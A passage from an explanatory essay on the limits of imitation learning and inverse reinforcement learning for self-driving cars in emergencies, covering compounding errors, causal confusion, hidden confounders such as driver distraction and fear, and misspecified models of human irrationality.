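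The basic idea is to count whole trips instead of steps. Suppose the driver always does the same thing in the same situation, and training picks from a finite list of candidate policies, one of which matches the driver exactly. A candidate that differs from the driver on a share δ of trips has only a (1 − δ)ⁿ chance of matching all n recorded trips. The candidates that match them all therefore differ from the driver on at most roughly log|Π|/n of trips, where |Π| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 10,000 recorded trips, that is 13.8/10,000, or about one trip in 700.

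This figure doesn't depend on the length of the trip, because a longer recording also gives more chances to catch a wrong candidate. The result doesn't contradict the quadratic bound either. A program that goes wrong at the first step on one trip in ten would almost certainly differ from the driver somewhere in 10,000 recordings, so training would reject it.

The conditions are hard to meet in an emergency. No candidate will match the driver if the driver reacted to something missing from the recordings. Drivers also differ, and the same driver might brake one day and swerve the next. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a weaker bound for experts who act with some randomness, in which the share is the square root of log|Π|/n. In the example, that raises the bound from one trip in 700 to about one in 27. If only one trip in many thousands contains an emergency,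 the program could get every emergency wrong and still stay within even the one-in-700 bound.

### Copying a steering angle

The argument also relies on the program matching the driver's action exactly. This makes sense for a choice between braking and not braking, but a steering wheel can turn to any angle. If the driver turns it 31.42 degrees and the program turns it 31.41, this standard counts the difference as a mistake, although nobody would notice it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a program can bring its average error arbitrarily close to zero and still never match the expert exactly. For continuous actions, it therefore matters whether these tiny errors grow.

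Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying errors can grow exponentially even in conditions that look safe. The expert acts smoothly and without randomness, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any nudge shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. For programs that respond smoothly to the current situation, they construct problems in which the penalty from running the program for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀε, up to a ceiling. Here ε is the size of the program's errors on the expert's data, not the chance of a mistake. After 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

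The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished using their experts' data. In both, deviations die out if nobody touches the controls, and the expert stops them too. But the two experts correct one kind of deviation in opposite directions, and the recordings contain no examples of it because the experts never let it start.

With one choice of numbers, a program that copies everything in the recordings multiplies any drift at each step by |1.5 + a| in the first system and by |a − 0.875| in the second, where a is how the program responds to drift. The first expert uses a = −1.5 and the second uses a = 0.875, so each removes the drift at once. If the program has no information about which system it is in, the best value of a is −0.3125, which makes both factors about 1.19, and the drift grows nearly a thousandfold in 40 steps. Doing nothing at all would have been safe in both systems,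 but it would not have been copying the expert.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. As policies trained for longer with ordinary cloning, their error on the expert's data fell, but they got worse at controlling the system. Random inputs did better than any of the trained policies.

If the system can be unstable, the error can grow as fast as 2ᵀ, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid this. That includes inverse reinforcement learning, unless the program can also try things out. At ten decisions per second, a two-second maneuver has 20 steps, over which 1.05ᵀ grows to less than 3 and 2ᵀ to more than a million. Both rates come from problems designed to be difficult, and a real car shouldn't be expected to follow them. But they suggest that a short maneuver is fairly safe from compounding error only if the system is stable. A car whose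 rear tires have begun to slide is plausibly unstable.

These theorems assume that the program doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, which is unlikely to be true for a car. Simchowitz and colleagues note that knowing how the system responds can prevent the exponential growth. Carmakers have good models of how their own vehicles steer and brake, but they know much less about what a frightened child or an oncoming driver will do next.

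Plain cloning also avoids the exponential growth of errors if the expert can keep the system stable and the expert's recordings cover the situations around the usual path as well as the path itself. Recordings of ordinary driving may come close to this coverage, since thousands of drivers pass through the same intersection at slightly different speeds and angles, but a handful of recorded swerves around children is too few to provide it.

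Another possible solution is to divide the steering wheel's range into small intervals and treat each as a separate action, so that exact matching becomes possible again. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can then compound in the same way. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* takes this approach and tries to limit those errors.

### Committing in advance

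*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices in robotics can prevent errors from growing exponentially. The first is action chunking, in which the program plans a short sequence of actions and carries it out without taking new observations. This helps because frequent corrections are harmful if they are slightly wrong. If the system is stable when left alone, the effects of an error fade while the sequence plays out. The paper shows that a fairly short sequence is then enough to keep the total error within a constant multiple of the copying error, however long the task lasts.

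A car left alone doesn't have this stability. If it is heading one degree off course at 20 m/s, it moves another 35 cm sideways every second until someone corrects it. Robot arms often avoid a similar problem because the program only chooses a target position, and a separate controller moves the arm there. A driving program could likewise choose a path and leave a controller to follow it. This should work well in ordinary traffic, but during a violent swerve the tires may not have enough grip to stay on the path. Committing to a sequence of actions is also risky in an emergency, because the child might stop or turn back before the program checks the road again.

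Chunking can fail badly where the stability condition doesn't hold. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, carrying out somewhat longer sequences of actions greatly improved success on a robot task that involves hanging up a tool. But chunking performed terribly on a simulated running robot, which had no separate controller to keep it stable.

Action chunking's success elsewhere may not have much to do with stability either. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks. They could best predict a person's action from what the robot's cameras had shown ten steps earlier. Programs that decided afresh at every step, but from an old observation, did at least as well as programs that used chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this partly to delays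 in human behavior and partly to smaller compounding errors. The first explanation is worrying for emergencies, because it means a program can copy people better by reacting as late as they do.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests more directly whether errors fade by themselves. Goyal added a small error to a single action at many points in twelve simulated robot tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. Most of the measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage, and letting the program choose a new action at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. At the median rate in three of the tasks, a deviation would grow by a quarter to a half over 24 steps. These results count against assuming that errors fade by themselves, but this growth is far slower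 than doubling at every step.

### Jolting the controls

The second practice that Zhang and colleagues analyze is adding noise while collecting the data. As the expert acts, a computer adds small random jolts to the controls. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, not the jolted one. The jolts cause deviations that the expert has to correct, so the program can learn the corrections. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the program learns from a mixture of jolted and ordinary recordings, its total error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. This holds even in an unstable system, as long as the system responds smoothly and the expert can keep it under control. In their experiments, adding noise did about as well as DAgger, without anyone having to comment on the program's mistakes.

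A simulator could jolt the wheel in the middle of a swerve, which nobody would do in a real car. The smoothness condition holds reasonably well until the car hits something, such as a curb, that abruptly changes its motion.

The condition on the expert is more of a problem. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake amplifies the error instead of correcting it, and a startled driver who steers too far one way and then too far the other may do the same. Adding jolts to such a drive would give the program more examples of losing control.

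### How little an emergency counts in the average

All of these methods aim for a low average error, and emergencies hardly affect the average. Suppose emergencies make up one step in 100,000 and the program gets every one wrong. This adds only 0.00001 to its average error. If that average is 0.001, emergencies account for 1 percent of its mistakes, and a developer who wants to lower the average will gain more from slightly smoother lane-keeping.

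The average gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose instead that a hurt child is a million times as bad as a dented car, that every mistake in an emergency hurts a child, and that every other mistake dents a car. The last two assumptions are far too pessimistic, but under all three, the 1 percent of mistakes made in emergencies would do about 10,000 times as much harm as all the others combined.

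Bagnell describes how to account for this by replacing the expert's preferred action with an estimate of how hard it would be for the expert to recover from each possible mistake. Developers can also give emergencies more weight in training. Both approaches require someone to decide how bad each outcome is, because the recordings don't contain that information. Extra weight also makes the program copy the few recorded swerves more closely, including any clumsiness in them.

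There may be no relevant swerves at all. If a trip contains a certain kind of emergency with probability p, the chance that N independent trips contain none is

$$(1-p)^N$$

The SHRP 2 counts of about 85 at-fault near-crashes and 4 at-fault crashes with pedestrians or cyclists give a rough idea of p. If the drivers covered roughly 50 million km, they had one such near-crash about every 600,000 km. The near-crash count omits some age groups and every event that wasn't the driver's fault, so one per 500,000 km is a reasonable guess. If an average trip is 10 km, p is then about one in 50,000 for these near-crashes and one in 1.25 million for the crashes.

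| Recorded trips | Chance of no such near-crash | Chance of no such crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 0% | 45% |

It takes about 150,000 trips to have a 95 percent chance of recording one of these near-crashes. A company with a large fleet can collect that many trips, but one example is not much to learn from, and only some near-crashes will involve a child running out from between parked cars. At ten decisions per second and an average speed of 40 km/h, a two-second near-crash every 500,000 km makes up roughly one step in 20 million, which is much rarer than the earlier figure of one in 100,000.

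Compounding errors make the shortage of emergency examples a bigger problem. The recordings contain emergencies only as often as human drivers get into them, and a program that drifts in its lane or follows too closely will get into them more often. It then has few examples to go by, so its first action is more likely to be wrong. A wrong action takes it into a situation for which it probably has no examples.

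### A perfect copy of a bad maneuver

Each of these theorems compares the program with the person it copies. In the quadratic bound, the program's cost is at most J(π*), the cost of what the human did, plus a penalty for imperfect copying. Perfect copying removes the penalty but leaves J(π*) unchanged.

A program can therefore fail in an emergency either by copying the driver badly or by accurately copying a poor response. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* similarly warns that even perfect imitation can lead to poor performance if the demonstrations fall short of what the expert intended.

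A developer may not be able to tell which failure occurred from the program's crash log alone, and would have to compare the program's action with what drivers did in similar situations. If most drivers braked and the program swerved, it copied them badly, and more recordings or one of the methods above might help. If most drivers also swerved, the program copied them correctly.

More data can't fix the second kind of failure. A program trained on a million more of the 1-second choices from Osnabrück would only reproduce people's mistakes more exactly.

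## Copying an action without seeing what caused it

More recordings also don't help if they all omit the cause of a driver's mistake. Suppose a driver is reading a message on her phone when the car ahead slows down, so she brakes late and hard. A camera facing the road records the slowing car and the late braking, but not the phone. A program that copies her driving from the recording can only connect the delay to the traffic, so it learns that late braking is right in that traffic.

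To use made-up numbers, suppose the driver is looking at a phone in a quarter of all recorded moments when a 20 m gap is closing at 4 m/s.

| What the data contain | Share of moments | Driver brakes within a second |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and glance, driver watching the road | 75% | 96% |
| Traffic and glance, driver looking at a phone | 25% | 4% |
| Traffic only | 100% | 73% |

The bottom row is the weighted average, 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.73. A clone that sees only the traffic copies the drivers perfectly by failing to brake 27 percent of the time, even though it has no phone to distract it. If the data include the glance, developers can train the clone with the glance as an input and then fix that input at "watching the road", so that the clone brakes 96 percent of the time.

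A program that always chose the most common action would brake here, but not if most of the drivers were distracted. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that naturalistic studies found inattention in the three seconds before about 80 percent of crashes and 65 percent of near-crashes. Inattention includes more than phone use, and some of those drivers may have looked up in time. But if 80 percent of the drivers in the table had been looking at a phone, only 22 percent would have braked within a second, and the most common action would have been to carry on. Giving crashes extra weight in training to make up for their rarity can therefore give extra weight to distraction too.

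Inferring a reward function from the same log has a similar problem. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data leave out blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that the doctors chose badly for a quarter of their patients. Benac and colleagues instead estimate how much missing information it would take to make all the decisions look optimal. This makes sense for doctors who had good reasons for their choices. But it would be a mistake to assume that the driver acted optimally, because a phone explains why she braked late but doesn't make that a good decision.

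### More information, worse driving

Extra information in a recording can also mislead a program trained to copy human actions. Causal confusion occurs when the program relies on something that accompanies the human's action in the data but didn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road the light stays off until the program brakes, so the program doesn't brake. If the dashboard is masked, the same kind of program has to rely on what is in the road, and it drives well.

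De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the program's input in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. The programs with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra information made a program better at predicting the expert's moves but worse at playing.

They also cite another team's driving results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A program that received its car's past positions was better at predicting held-out demonstrations than one that didn't. When the two programs drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the program with the history did worse on all three measures.

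History misleads a program that imitates people because people usually keep doing what they were just doing. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the program makes ten decisions per second, the braking takes up 30 steps, and the driver starts braking in only the first. A program that repeats the previous action gets the other 29 right but misses that first step, which matters most in an emergency. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

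Training the program to predict further ahead seems to help. *BPP* (2026), a paper on robots that use their own history, found that policies trained to predict 50 actions at a time relied less on misleading correlations than policies trained to predict 10. Training to predict 50 helped even when the robot carried out only 10 of them before observing again, so a car might get some of the benefit without committing to a long maneuver.

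De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searching for the subset that works. To search, they either ask an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or let the program act and score each run. A few dozen scored runs were enough in the two control tasks. But they note that it may not be possible to put a human driver in danger to see what the driver does, and scoring the runs requires a reward function.

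*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving models trained as a single system still exploit shortcuts in their data, a form of causal confusion. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) presents a way to check and repair a driving program without retraining it, using physics and geometry to judge which parts of the scene could matter. Such a check might catch a program that relies on a dashboard light, but it couldn't catch the effect of the phone, because nothing in the scene corresponds to it.

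### Noise that lasts

The phone is an unobserved confounder, a cause missing from the data that affects both the situation the program is shown and the action it should copy. While the driver reads, her car gets closer to the one ahead and she fails to brake. The dashboard light is a different problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) repeats a criticism from *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that de Haan's examples have no hidden cause. The program's input includes everything that influenced the expert, and the program fails because its own actions take it into situations unlike those in the data.

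Swamy and colleagues study hidden causes that last for several steps. Their main example is a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone to the left and keeps pushing, so in the recordings a drone that is already on the left tends to go further left. A program may learn to steer left whenever it is on the left. They write the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1}$$

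Here π_E(s_t) is what the expert means to do in situation s_t, and u_t is a new disturbance at step t. The older disturbance, u_{t−1}, affects both the current action and the previous one, which helped produce the current situation. The program's input and the action it learns to copy therefore share a disturbance, and the program attributes some of that disturbance's effect to the situation.

A simplified steering example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a frightened driver means to correct half of the car's sideways offset at every step, and each jolt of fear pushes two consecutive actions in the same direction, as often left as right. The action is the distance the car moves sideways before the next step. If the jolts have variance σ², the offset has variance 4σ², and the covariance between the offset and the noise in the action is σ². With unlimited data, the best straight-line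 fit has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,a_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)} = -0.5 + \frac{\sigma^2}{4\sigma^2} = -0.25$$

At each step, the clone corrects only a quarter of the offset, half as much as the driver intended. The size of the jolts cancels out of the calculation, so mild fear that lasts does as much damage as violent fear. If each jolt affects five actions, or half a second at ten decisions per second, the clone corrects about 9 percent. If the car starts a meter off course, the driver's intended steering would leave it 12.5 cm off after three steps, and this clone's steering would leave it 76 cm off.

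Fear and startle plausibly behave like this, since a driver who has tensed up won't relax within a tenth of a second. But the equation assumes that the disturbance is added to what the driver meant to do. That is reasonable for a tense arm that pulls the wheel too far, but not for a foot on the wrong pedal. Swamy and colleagues note that without this assumption, the data can at best put limits on what the expert's policy could be.

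### Why panic doesn't average out

Errors caused by panic cancel out in a large data set if they are independent and unbiased, because some drivers turn too far and others not far enough. Suppose the correct steering angle is 30 degrees and each driver misses it by about 20 degrees in a random direction. The average of N drivers is then typically off by 20/√N degrees, or 0.2 degrees for 10,000 drivers. But if fear also pulls every driver 5 degrees to the right, the average is off by about 5 degrees even with 10,000 drivers. The participants in Wang's simulator may have shared a bias of this kind, since they steered right more than twice as often as left.

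Methods for removing noise also fail to remove a bias that all drivers share. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) assumes that the noise averages zero. It explains that this loses no generality because any other average can be counted as part of the expert's policy. The mathematics is sound, but it means that a panic response common to all drivers counts as something they intended.

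Unbiased errors can also fail to cancel. In the steering example, the jolts average zero over the whole drive, but not over the moments when the car is already off to the right, because jolts to the right put it there. A clone learns what people do in each kind of situation, so the errors cancel only if they average zero within that kind of situation.

Averaging people's actions can produce a mistake that none of them made. If half the drivers swerve left around a child and half swerve right, a program that learns the average steering angle drives straight at the child.

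### What the remedies need from crash data

Developers may not notice the problem in ordinary tests. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained programs to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze in the wind. The programs had access to a compass that the wind disturbed. Standard methods that used the compass did about as well as the others while the wind stayed as it was in training, but never reached the goal when the wind changed. Of the methods that ignored the compass, the one that did best in the smaller maze succeeded 91 percent of the time there but only 45 percent in the larger maze, where another method succeeded 59 percent of the time. These methods need a diagram of what causes what, which is easy to supply for a simulated robot but much harder for a frightened driver.

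The most direct remedy is to record the driver. Studies like SHRP 2 already film the driver's face, which let Sarkar and colleagues use the driver's last glance to predict the maneuver. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) describes a newer data set with 373,488 paired images of the driver's face and the road, from 35 people driving in real traffic. But large collections of crash videos often come from the internet, with no view of the driver. For one set of 2,000 such videos, *DiffAttn* (2026) reports that five people supplied gaze data for each frame. Their gaze shows where a viewer looks when watching a crash, but not whether the driver was looking at a phone.

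Gaze data can also teach a program which parts of the scene matter. In *GABRIL* (2025), by Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, people drove in a simulator while a device tracked their eyes, and training then encouraged the program to focus where they had looked. This improved on plain cloning by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones. The program needs no gaze data once it is driving. But the method doesn't address the copycat problem. It also relies on people looking at what matters, and the team threw out every drive in which the person was distracted or drove poorly.

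Swamy and colleagues' remedy needs no extra recording. It uses an instrument, a variable that affects the action through the situation but is unrelated to the noise. In the steering example, the offset one step earlier can serve as an instrument because it came before the jolt that affects both the current offset and the current action. The developer can recover the correct figure of one half by comparing how the current offset and the current action each vary with that earlier offset. If each jolt affects five actions, the developer has to go back four steps, or 0.4 seconds. The earlier situation must still help predict the current one, which is a problem in an emergency because a child who ran out 0.3 seconds ago is absent from the situation 0.4 seconds ago.

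Recent work confirms that lasting noise makes instruments less useful. Shao and colleagues found that their method did worse as they lengthened the noise from 1 step to 20. The method also requires the noise to fade before the episode ends, so it doesn't fit a fright that lasts until the crash. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, name driver fatigue and phone use as hidden causes and offer a test for how far back a developer has to go to find a usable instrument. With enough data, the test was right more than 80 percent of the time on a simulated moon lander and two simulated walking robots. The researchers warn that the method may do worse if the pattern of the noise changes over time, as it would when a calm driver is suddenly frightened.

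Methods such as DAgger let the program drive while an expert corrects it. This avoids the hidden cause because neither a phone nor fear influences the expert's corrections, but it can't fix existing crash recordings.

Developers can also leave out distracted drivers if they know who was distracted. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) proposes training on the cars around the recording car and leaves filtering out unsafe drivers to future work. A car's cameras will rarely show whether the driver in the next lane is holding a phone. Filtering also removes scarce data. If the inattention rates above applied to SHRP 2's at-fault events with pedestrians and cyclists, about 30 of the 85 near-crashes and perhaps one of the 4 crashes would remain.

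Developers can filter out drivers who were using phones and still have many drivers left in the data. But if they filtered out every frightened driver, they would lose most of the emergencies, and many of the remaining drivers would be those who never saw the danger.

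## Working out values from rushed actions

Developers don't have to throw away recordings of frightened drivers if they can model what fear and haste do to a decision. Inverse reinforcement learning can then look for the reward function that best explains the recorded acts, after allowing for mistakes. The usual allowance is the Boltzmann model, which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe as the most popular model of noisy choice in this kind of work. If R(s, a) is how good action a is in situation s, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it with probability

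$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(s,a')}}$$

The sum runs over all available actions, and β sets the person's precision. At β = 0, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

In this formula β and R appear only as a product. A driver with β = 2 who thinks sparing a dog is 1 point better than sparing a fence behaves exactly like a driver with β = 1 who thinks it is 2 points better. We can therefore infer β times the reward from behavior, but not either one separately.

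This does no harm if β is the same throughout the data, since, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behavior is best. But it causes errors when a program combines calm and rushed behavior. Suppose a driver steers around a pothole 95 percent of the time on ordinary drives, and in emergencies spares a child instead of a parked car 88 percent of the time. The gaps in βR are ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the pothole and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.0 for the child. A program that assumes a single β will infer that missing the pothole matters about one and a half times as much as sparing the child.

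### Weaker preferences or random key presses

Sütfeld and colleagues fitted a value to each obstacle in the Osnabrück simulator, and each of these values is already the product of β and reward. When participants had 4 seconds to choose, the boy's value was 0.64 higher than the man's, which gave the boy a 65.5 percent chance of being saved. When they had 1 second, the range of the fitted values halved. If haste halves every gap, the boy's chance falls to 1/(1 + e^(−0.32)), or about 58 percent.

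Haste might instead make people press a random key in some trials and choose as usual in the rest. When an obstacle is beside an empty lane, a random press hits it half the time, so random presses in 24 percent of trials would account for the whole 12 percent error rate with 1 second. The boy's chance would then be 0.76 × 65.5 + 0.24 × 50, or about 62 percent.

Sütfeld and colleagues report only the first of these three percentages. The other two and the table below come from an illustrative calculation based on their figures.

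| Gap in value with 4 seconds | Better option spared, 4 seconds | If haste halves the gap | If 24% of presses are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (boy and man) | 65.5% | 58% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 87% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 88% |

Telling 58 percent from 62 percent reliably would take about 1,300 choices between a boy and a man, and the experiment had about six for each pair. Very unequal pairs are much more useful, because random presses would keep people from sparing the better option more than 88 percent of the time, while with halved gaps that figure would keep rising as the gap grew. At a gap of 6 points, fewer than 100 choices would usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

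The results give weak evidence of such a ceiling. With 1 second, the values at the two ends of the scale, for the empty lane and for groups, were no longer well separated from their neighbors. Random presses would cause this, because they would make the choices nearly the same for gaps of 4 and 6 points. But with so few choices per pair, the pattern could be due to chance.

The broad ranking of people above animals and animals above objects holds either way, because halving a gap doesn't change which obstacle has the higher value, and random presses pull every percentage toward 50 but not past it. Mistakes that favor one direction are more dangerous. The Osnabrück researchers balanced which obstacle appeared in which lane, so a tendency to veer right would have canceled out. Real roads aren't balanced this way. Where people drive on the right, oncoming cars are on the left and the nearest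 sidewalk is on the right, so the same tendency would look like a preference for hitting pedestrians.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

The Boltzmann model is one example of a planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for the process that turns a reward function into actions. They prove that any reward function can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner. This is true even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more recordings alone can't show which reward function is the person's.

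Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation of a driver's behavior is probably more complicated than several absurd ones, so choosing the simplest explanation would probably miss it. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and running the two together gives the driver's policy. The explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.

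One possible explanation of the driver's behavior combines a reward function that gives 1 point whenever the driver follows the policy and 0 otherwise with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This explanation needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. But it implies that a driver who hit the accelerator by mistake wanted to hit it and drove perfectly.

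A sensible explanation has to contain far more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full explanation would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is qualitative, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture.

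The standard reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann also hope is right, is that modest assumptions about human error may be enough to infer a person's values. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the program is already given what the person wants in some of the situations.

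Comparable assumptions for emergencies might be these:

- A driver's values don't change in the second after a child appears.
- Nobody would rather hit something than hit nothing.
- Haste makes people late, imprecise or blind to some of their options, but doesn't make them aim for what they want to avoid.

Sütfeld and colleagues relied on the second assumption when they counted every collision as a mistake if the other lane was empty, which gave them an error rate to apply to harder choices. The third assumption rules out a driver who wants to hit the child but always does the opposite. The first is the most doubtful, because fear may temporarily change what people care about. It does if Frey and colleagues are right that self-preservation dominates early in a shipwreck.

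### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave too much weight to immediate rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Half of the 12 also acted somewhat randomly. They used a neural network as the planner and gave it 8,000 demonstrations. They then had a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured what share of the achievable reward it collected.

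| How the program treated the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned it with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect the result in the bottom row. Yet the version in that row predicted behavior better. In new grids with the same rewards, it correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from near-perfect planning. A program can evidently predict a driver's actions while being almost completely wrong about what the driver wants.

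Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about learning people's biases, because they judged that the loss from neural networks' imperfect planning outweighed the benefit. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planning method recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9 percent. But when the demonstrator was noisy and otherwise unbiased, the exact method recovered only 8.7 percent and the network 91.4 percent. Rushed drivers are surely more like the noisy demonstrator, so the case for learning their mistakes is stronger than the overall conclusion suggests.

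### When mistakes help

Mistakes can even make values easier to infer if the program knows what kind of mistakes they are. Because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and Boltzmann noise. In small, randomly generated decision problems, seven of the eight kinds led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at some level of severity and with enough data.

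Their driving simulation shows why. A driver had to merge, and a program had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead usually did the same, but if they cared enough about speed, they left the road to overtake. Because the shortsighted drivers' behavior depended on their reward function, it gave the program more information about it. With three-step drivers, the program's average score was equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50 percent. With seven-step drivers, the equivalent probability was 25 percent, no better than guessing at random.

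Noise in a driver's choices can reveal how strong a preference is. A driver who never made mistakes would always spare a child over a dog, whether the child mattered slightly more or vastly more. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 would spare the child 52 percent of the time if the difference in value were 0.1 and 95 percent of the time if it were 3. Random key presses don't reveal this strength, because they are equally common whatever the difference.

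Modeling a person's irrationality incorrectly does much more damage than the irrationality itself. When Chan and colleagues had the program treat other kinds of irrationality as Boltzmann noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior altogether. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. The program infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. A driver who swerves around a child into the path of a van may likewise not have looked beyond the child. A program that models the driver as having foreseen the whole maneuver will infer that the driver accepted a head-on collision.

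The model of a person's irrationality needn't be exact. In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong severity still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even assuming the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness was an improvement.

### How wrong the model can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the assumed model affect the inferred values. They first proved that when actions are continuous, like steering angles, for any set of recordings there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation but whose values are very different from the ones the program infers. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of precisely the actions that were recorded, which real fear is unlikely to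 do. In one example, the person gives a billion times the normal weight to a tiny range of actions around the recorded one.

Their second result is more encouraging. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the person's true values and θ̂ the program's estimate. Let π* be the person's actual policy and π̂ the assumed one. Then, under a condition on both policies,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\theta}-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat{\pi})\big]$$

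The right side measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when different values lead to more distinct behavior. Because the left side is squared, reducing the model's error to a quarter halves the limit on the typical error in the values.

The condition, log-concavity, roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as something's value rises, it can't become more likely again as the value rises further. Panic could break this rule. A driver might carry on toward a paper bag, brake for a dog, and freeze at the sight of a child. Failing to brake could then mean that the driver either didn't care at all or cared so much that they froze.

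Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program had to infer the landing pad's location from a policy cloned from their play. The error in the inferred location shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward the cloned policy, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a huge error in the location. This doesn't conflict with Chan and colleagues' results, since Boltzmann noise can be a very inaccurate model of a short-sighted person. But the game wasn't frightening, and the researchers could measure the human policy directly, which is hard for emergencies that happen once.

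### The driver who never considered steering

A program also has to know which actions the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and wants to pay more for fewer peanuts.

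Suppose a driver brakes and hits a child at low speed, although the next lane was free. A program starts out thinking it equally likely that the driver cares about the child and that the driver cares only about a smooth ride. With β = 1 and made-up rewards, the options look like this:

| | Carry on | Brake | Steer into the free lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who cares about the child | −10 | −4 | 0 |
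| Driver who cares about a smooth ride | 0 | −1 | −3 |

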